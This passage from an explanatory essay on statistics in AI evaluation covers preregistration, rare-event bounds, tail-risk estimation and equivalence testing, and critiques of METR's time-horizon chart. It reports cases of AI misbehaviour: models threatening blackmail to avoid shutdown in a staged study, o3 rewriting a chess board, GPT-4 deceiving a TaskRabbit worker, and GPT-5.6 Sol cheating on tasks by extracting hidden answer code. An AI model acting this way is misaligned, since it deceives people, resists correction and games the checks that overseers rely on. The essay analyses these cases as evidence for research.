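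The projection is more useful than the 43%. Extra votes make the human ranking much harder to exploit, but they do little for a single judge with a single prompt, because its quirks remain. These are estimates from a model of the noise, and no developer has tried to game the improved design. Averaging also wouldn't prevent a developer from tuning a model to score well with all three judges. Messing's declared interests include a forthcoming job at Google DeepMind and shares in AI companies.

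### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For A and B, the plan would name the prompt, judge, metric, exclusion rules, number of tasks and runs, model versions and statistical test. If the evaluator later removes two tasks, a reader can check whether the plan allowed it.

In medicine, a researcher usually can't see the outcome before the trial, but an evaluator can run an existing model privately a hundred times and then register whichever configuration scored best. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher fixes the configuration and the rules for which models qualify, then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

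They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. For the first, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. For the second, models chose which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model released, 17 of the 23 review hacks and 32 of the 44 diary hacks failed.

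In the diary result, someone guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of successes reached by chance would fail on a fresh attempt, close to the observed 73%. The new model may therefore have had little more effect than new data would have. The reviews are better evidence than the diary result, because every "AI" label was an error.

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered a test of their own method, in which six of seven hacks failed on the next model, Grok 4.20. With seven cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 49% to 97%. In their sample, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. An evaluator could use this method to choose a judge, but not to choose A, because the claim is about A.

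Other preregistered evaluations from 2026 show what a plan changes in practice:

- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed its main claims, their expected sizes and the wording it would use if each one failed. Nine of the thirteen predicted outcomes held exactly as written, and readers can see that four did not.
- *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, departed from its plan. The plan excluded empty answers and averaged the results for each scenario. The researchers instead scored individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones an omission score of 4, far above the 0.5 threshold in the hypothesis. They disclose that under the original rules, five of six models pass the test and GPT-5.2 doesn't (p = 0.08). They also list a planned check of one grading method against physicians that they didn't run.
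- *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had a stricter rule for its fourth study: any recorded deviation would turn every claim into "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict for that study.
- *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its grading rules before collecting data, because criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. Its software also stopped if a provider returned a different model version from the one in the plan.

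In these cases preregistration let readers see where the researchers had departed from the plan or got unexpected results, which is what a hostile reviewer needs. A vague plan gives much less protection. If the plan for A and B is only to "exclude faulty tasks", the evaluator is still free to make the choice that moved the p-value from 0.07 to 0.04.

### What other defences leave open

A held-out task set lets the evaluator choose a prompt on some tasks and measure it on others. The evaluator could try ten prompts for A on 100 of the 500 tasks, then run the best one once on the other 400. Any luck that helped that prompt win doesn't carry over to the new score, and the margin of error on A's lead widens only from 4.3 points to 4.8. *Strangers to Themselves* used this method and scored its test set once. The held-out set stops protecting the result if the evaluator dislikes the score, changes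 the prompt and runs the same 400 tasks again. It also doesn't help if the 500 tasks as a whole favour A.

Publishing a count of everything the evaluator tried lets readers estimate the inflation. If ten variants of A were tried and the noise is 1 point, a reader can subtract about 1.5 points from the best variant's score. This subtracts too much if the variants' scores tend to rise and fall together, or if some variants really are better. The larger problem is that readers have to trust the count, which can be too low because evaluators forget informal trials or deliberately leave out results.

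The evaluator can instead report every reasonable analysis, so that readers see whether A leads under most combinations of prompt, judge and exclusion rule. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configurations and reporting all of them, which makes it harder to hide an awkward result. Thomas and colleagues object that the researcher still chooses which checks to include. For example, an evaluator could report twenty prompts that all suit A. B's developer should therefore be able to propose some of the analyses before the evaluator runs them.

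Releasing the task-level results lets a critic try other metrics, exclusions and tests without rerunning the models. A critic could immediately find the ±0.12 margin, for example. But if the evaluator ran A ten times and released the complete results of only the best run, every recalculation would reproduce the inflated score. The release has to include all the runs, and a critic can't directly tell whether any are missing.

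An evaluator independent of the developers has less reason to favour A, but a developer can still select which version to submit. Chatbot Arena's operators didn't build the models they ranked, and its voters didn't know which model was which, yet developers could still choose among private variants. An independent evaluator should make each developer name one version before seeing any scores, and should reserve the right to publish the result whichever model wins. The evaluator may also prefer a striking result to a dull one, so the plan and all runs still need to be public.

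## What can be claimed from rare events, few trials or no difference?

The arguments so far mostly concern scores from hundreds of tasks, but safety findings often rest on less evidence, such as one alarming transcript, ten attempts at a simulated attack, or a trial that found no significant difference.

Suppose A deleted a user's files without permission on one of its 500 tasks, and B never did. People could cite that record for four different claims:

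| Claim | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| It can happen: A can delete files without permission. | One genuine case is enough. |
| It happens this often: A does it on 0.2% of tasks. | The 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%. |
| It happens more than before, or more than with another model. | One case against none gives a p-value of 1. |
| It does not happen: B never does it. | B could still do it on up to 0.6% of tasks. |

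### One case can be enough

One case is enough to show that a model can do something, though not how often it does it. If model A's developer had promised that A never deletes files without permission, one genuine deletion would refute the promise. Chance is a serious rival explanation only when the model could have produced the behavior by accident. A model can easily give a false answer by accident, but it can't complete a long chain of connected steps that way.

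Critics of existence claims therefore ask what the case shows. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ask this about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals it isn't supposed to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which looked like an invented phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

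A critic can dispute how a test scenario was staged. In a study by Anthropic, models read fictional emails showing that an employee planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some models threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* how the team had closed off the harmless options. If a model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane.

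Prompting can also undermine a case. According to a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the prompts aren't public. They make a similar objection to a study in which models gave wrong answers after the researchers instructed them to, because the result may only show that models follow instructions.

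The third dispute is about grading. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad moves.

Lynch replied that the team had tried to make the demonstration as harmful as possible, to show people what the risk looks like, and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said that the study had been prominently described as a stress test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, objected to having his work grouped with the rest. His team had compared matching conditions, only one of which led the model to expect retraining. Summerfield and colleagues cite that design as an example of a good control.

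Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. A staged scenario that leaves Claude Opus 4 few other ways to avoid shutdown can show that the model can write a blackmail threat under those conditions, but it is very weak evidence that the model tends to blackmail people. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and we can only tell by seeing whether it keeps happening.

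An evaluator with a single case should publish the whole prompt and transcript, the number of attempts it took to produce the case, and the result of running the scenario without the element suspected of causing the behavior.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much a few trials can establish. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

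With ten attempts, the evaluator can calculate an exact interval from the probability of each possible result. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. This interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and the one for 6 of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%. The Wilson interval recommended earlier for small task sets is slightly narrower, at 11% to 60% for 3 of 10. The estimate that the April checkpoint finishes 30% of the time is therefore very imprecise.

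The claim that the newer checkpoint is better is also weak. If the two were equally good, the nine successes would be spread at random over the 20 attempts, and a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. With the old checkpoint at three successes, the new one would have needed nine for the difference to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 30% to 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

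The claim that the model can finish the range is much stronger. No earlier model had finished it, and no model gets through 32 dependent steps by luck, so one complete attempt would have been enough to support the claim.

A separate claim is that the April checkpoint was better than its predecessors. It finished in three of its ten attempts and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, in none of ten, which gives a p-value of 0.21. A model with a 26% chance of finishing each attempt would still fail all ten about one time in twenty. But six earlier models made 40 attempts in total with the same computing budget and never finished, and three out of ten against none out of 40 gives a p-value of 0.006. That comparison slightly favors Mythos Preview because it pools Opus 4.6 with weaker models. The newer checkpoint finished in six of ten attempts, which gives a p-value of 0.01 against Opus 4.6 alone.

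Partial progress contains more information than a pass or a fail. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But a model that gets stuck at step 11 never attempts the steps that depend on it, so the sample is ten attempts, not 320 steps. AISI's chart shades the range from the worst attempt to the best, which is not a confidence interval.

More attempts on this one network would be weak evidence about others, and AISI accepts this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, treats comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence than those on its 70 narrower tasks, because AISI has so few ranges. In April, AISI limited its claim to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. The ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

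Changing one grade in ten attempts also moves the success rate by ten percentage points. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's model on the same range, while AISI's May post reports 3 and doesn't explain the change. Both counts show that GPT-5.5 can finish the range.

### How many clean trials show that something does not happen?

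In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had concluded from the April failure that AI models couldn't complete the range would have had to withdraw the claim.

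Failing to observe something can only put an upper limit on its rate. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So

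p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator sees no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, the rate could still be 3%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would then need about 47,000 trials. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which puts all of the 5% risk on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval puts only half of it there and, with no failures, reaches about 3.7/n, so the evaluator should say which one they used.

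Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 harmful answers a day from a model that gets a million queries.

A critic can also dispute how many of the trials count. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. An evaluator who runs each of 100 prompts 100 times and counts 10,000 trials is making the pooling mistake described earlier. The limit for new prompts could then be nearer 3% than 0.03%.

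Refusals also reduce the number of usable trials. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found "no confirmed instances", but two of the models frequently refused to take part. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the work if it had taken part. If 40 of 100 trials ended in refusals and the other 60 showed no sabotage, the upper limit on the sabotage rate when the model does the work would be 3/60, or 5%.

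These limits apply only to situations like the tested ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of an unusual kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and never on other requests. Its overall rate of misbehavior is then 1 in 1,000. If the test set contained none of the unusual requests, 30,000 trials without misbehavior would put the limit at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

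Testing one answer per prompt can miss many harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the models' safety training. For each request, they compared the single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

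| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model classified the answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, those errors alone would account for almost all of Olmo's 17.9%, because each request had 10,000 answers. An evaluator who publishes figures like these should have people check the flagged answers.

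Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it refuse less often. They sample answers from this unsafe version and then weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = average of (probability under the original model/probability under the unsafe one) for harmful answers, counting harmless answers as 0

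Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives one once in ten. Suppose also that each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

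The method is unreliable when the unsafe version rarely produces one kind of failure, a problem *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of this kind, most runs will miss them and give about half the true rate. Occasionally a run will include one, and its enormous weight will push the estimate far too high. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples is a good check for rates of around 1 in 1,000, but it can't confirm a rate of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

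*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and keeps shifting sampling effort towards half-written answers that look likely to turn harmful.

These methods estimate the risk of a given query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast the worst query in a set much larger than the one they tested, an approach that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes from direct estimation. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). In the extreme tail, they assume a straight line:

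log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their main test, which covered query sets of several sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to look for problems, but they are weaker support for a claim that a model is safe, because a tenfold error can be the difference between a failure every year and one every month.

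The "deployment" queries in this test also came from the same source as the evaluation queries, an AI model told to write requests about dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues assume that the two sets have the same distribution and acknowledge that real use may differ. That difference could matter a lot, because Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

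### No significant difference is not no effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

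Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%; p = 0.76). The trial can't establish that language models are no help to beginners. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to under 2% or raising it to 17%.

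The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five laboratory tasks in the trial. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. People with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit and some harm, and the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 22 steps aren't independent evidence, because a person has to pass the early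 steps to reach the later ones.

Someone who wants to show that models help could instead pick the cell-culture result. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Among everyone assigned, the p-value was 0.059. Dropping the people who left early weakens the protection random assignment gives, and cell culture was one of several tasks that could have come out significant.

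The remedy is equivalence testing, which directly tests for the absence of a meaningful effect. The evaluator first names a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose readers would ignore any gap below 5 points between models A and B. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that A leads by 5 points or more and one against the hypothesis that B does. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim the models are equivalent to within 5 points. Both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5.

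For the original results, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points. The two models therefore aren't equivalent, even though A's lead wasn't significant at the usual 95% level.

A safety claim usually needs only the upper test, because nobody objects if a model helps a would-be attacker less than expected. If the margin for the biology trial had been a doubling of the completion rate, the trial would have narrowly failed to rule it out, since the published interval gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of roughly 2.2. It would have passed with a margin of three, which is why the evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, not to rule one out, and they note that nobody agrees on how much help to novices would be meaningful. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people finished, a trial would need roughly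 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

Equivalence testing also gives developers a better incentive. If "no significant difference" counts as evidence of safety, a developer is most likely to get that result from a small, noisy study. Such a study fails an equivalence test because its confidence interval is too wide.

### Acting on weak evidence

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept almost any sign of it as evidence. They think that judging evidence by the stakes leads to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that isn't credible damages the whole field. For example, Transformer reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, soon cited their paper as proof that evaluations for scheming rest on "a flawed methodology", although the paper itself calls for more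 rigorous research because the risk is serious.

Summerfield and colleagues are right about how to assess evidence, but that doesn't settle what to do about it. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

assuming that the precaution works. If the harm would be 100 times as costly as the precaution, a probability above 1% is enough, and evidence far too weak for a published finding can justify that. The p-value isn't the probability in this formula, so a decision-maker has to combine the result with everything else they know. A researcher who exaggerates the evidence to get a precaution adopted makes that judgement harder, because the stakes then count twice.

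AISI's advice after the April test was proportionate. It recommended prompt security updates, access controls and proper logging, which are worth having even if the true success rate is 7%. Blocking a model's release costs far more and invites a legal challenge. The evaluation group Apollo Research, which Transformer quotes, warned in January 2024 that evaluations couldn't yet withstand that kind of scrutiny.

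Waiting for strong evidence also has drawbacks. Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing preliminary results early is sometimes right when models change every few months, though they think the field has favoured speed too much. A laboratory with one worrying transcript can publish it promptly, presented as a single transcript, with the prompt and the number of attempts, and start a controlled study the same week.

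## How have prominent results held up when attacked?

METR's chart of how long a task AI agents can complete is among the most quoted and most disputed measurements in AI. Two Apple papers on the limits of reasoning in language models have also drawn detailed public criticism. Critics found real faults in all three, but some faults weakened the main claims much less than others.

### How METR measures a time horizon

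METR claims that the length of the software tasks the best agents can complete is growing exponentially. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time at about four months since 2024.

The chart's unit is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone.

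To get the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a second and none takes more than 30 hours.

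Each agent attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how fast the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

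In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together these imply that the curve relating success to task length is shallow, with a slope (β) of about 0.6. It predicts success on 81% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks.

To compute a confidence interval, METR resamples the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. This method accounts for the grouping of related tasks, and the resulting intervals are wide. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported 8.5 to 55 hours.

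The intervals are widest for the strongest models because those models fail few of the suite's tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR labels all horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take the warning about "extremely noisy" measurements literally.

### Attacks on single values

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The post also objects to METR's curve, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes even though the model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures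 lowered the whole curve.

METR largely accepts the point about sparse tasks. In its March post, it says that the choice of tasks is the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and that the published intervals already include this uncertainty.

METR also tested whether public tasks had inflated the scores, by recalculating each model's time horizon using only the 194 private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from four public machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had succeeded far more often than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

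The results also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Higher scores lowered the horizon because the fitting method gives more weight to failures that the curve rates as unlikely. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 counts ten times as heavily as one with a predicted probability of 1 in 2. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, so that it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tried about a dozen other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

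The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data tend to be. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere between 0% and 60%.

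ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong blogger, used METR's released data to examine a different problem with the human times. METR averages only the successful attempts, so it ignores people who tried a task and gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that allowing for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR's correction lowered the horizons, so we can't conclude that the published ones are simply too high.

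One fault was a mistake in METR's fitting program. Until 3 March 2026, the program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. The interval did not account for the mistake, but it was so wide that the corrected estimate of 12 hours was still well inside it.

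The most damaging problem for a single value concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

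| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The three rules measure different things. The first measures what Sol achieves legitimately when it is free to cheat. The second, which discards the attempts where it cheated, is meant to measure what Sol could do if it never cheated, but it left no data for several long tasks. The third counts the exploits as legitimate solutions. None of the confidence intervals account for the choice of rule, and the interval for the first excludes the estimates from the other two.

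METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. A critic might distrust that conclusion because OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR disclosed the arrangement, said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

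### Attacks on the trend

Errors that would make a single estimate useless can leave the trend almost unchanged, because the trend covers such a large range. Lee gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 180 times as long, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and if it were 66 hours, 3.5 months. A thirteenfold range in the model's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about two months. METR fits its trend to many models, so the trend depends even less on any one of them.

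An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3, but finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Only an error that grows with task length can change the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the released data. Those people would have finished faster than a typical expert, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated instead, the true trend would be shallower.

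A deeper objection is that the time a task takes humans may be the wrong measure of its difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the premise flawed. METR now describes human time as a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how imperfectly the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. He estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and fitted the relationship between difficulty and human time without assuming its shape. Difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily with human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier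 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Fithian's result suggests that equal steps on the chart understate recent progress relative to earlier progress. On Lee's figures, most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 40 minutes of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 fell in the easy stretch. The rise from 40 minutes to GPT-5's 3 hours came after that stretch and took only eight months.

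Witkin's *Against the METR graph* disputes the link between METR's tasks and real work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin acknowledges that METR had listed these differences itself. He considers METR less open about the people whose completion times it used, and describes them as a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR now says they have about five years' relevant experience on average and mostly attended leading universities. It also says they know less about each task's background than someone who does similar work in their job, so a 2-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

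Until 2026 there was little evidence on how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that time horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that horizons at 80% success are growing far more slowly than the chart's extrapolations predict.

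A rough calculation supports much of Naam's argument. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is less than a fifth of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But the increase from March implies a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so reliability barely improved. These are extrapolations from two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range OpenAI reported. The mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may also have changed.

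METR addressed some of these criticisms in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

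The exponential trend has therefore held up for self-contained software tasks that a program can score. Individual estimates of the longest horizons are reliable only to within a factor of several. METR never supported the popular reading that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do half of any professional's 12-hour jobs. In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main researchers complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

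### GSM-Symbolic and the missing significance tests

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked in *GSM-Symbolic* whether language models reason about mathematics or match patterns they have seen. The models they tested are long out of date, but the dispute over the paper's statistics is still instructive. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They also made harder and easier versions, and one called NoOp that adds an irrelevant remark to each question.

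They tested 25 models and drew attention to four results:

- scores varied noticeably between the 50 versions;
- most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions;
- scores fell and varied more as questions got longer;
- irrelevant remarks caused large drops.

The paper concluded that the models were not performing formal reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested these claims in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post for the ICLR conference. The first claim was the weakest. A model that answers 74% of questions correctly has a standard error of 4.4 points on a 100-question test, so its scores on 50 independent tests would typically span about 20 points. Llama3-8B-instruct got 74% on the original questions, but its scores on the 50 versions spanned only about 12 points. They varied less than they would by chance alone with fresh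 questions, probably because all 50 versions reused the same templates.

The claim about increasing variation failed for a similar reason. Pass/fail scores vary most when the success rate is near 50%. If harder questions lower a model's success rate from 90% towards 50%, its scores will vary more even if nothing else about the model changes.

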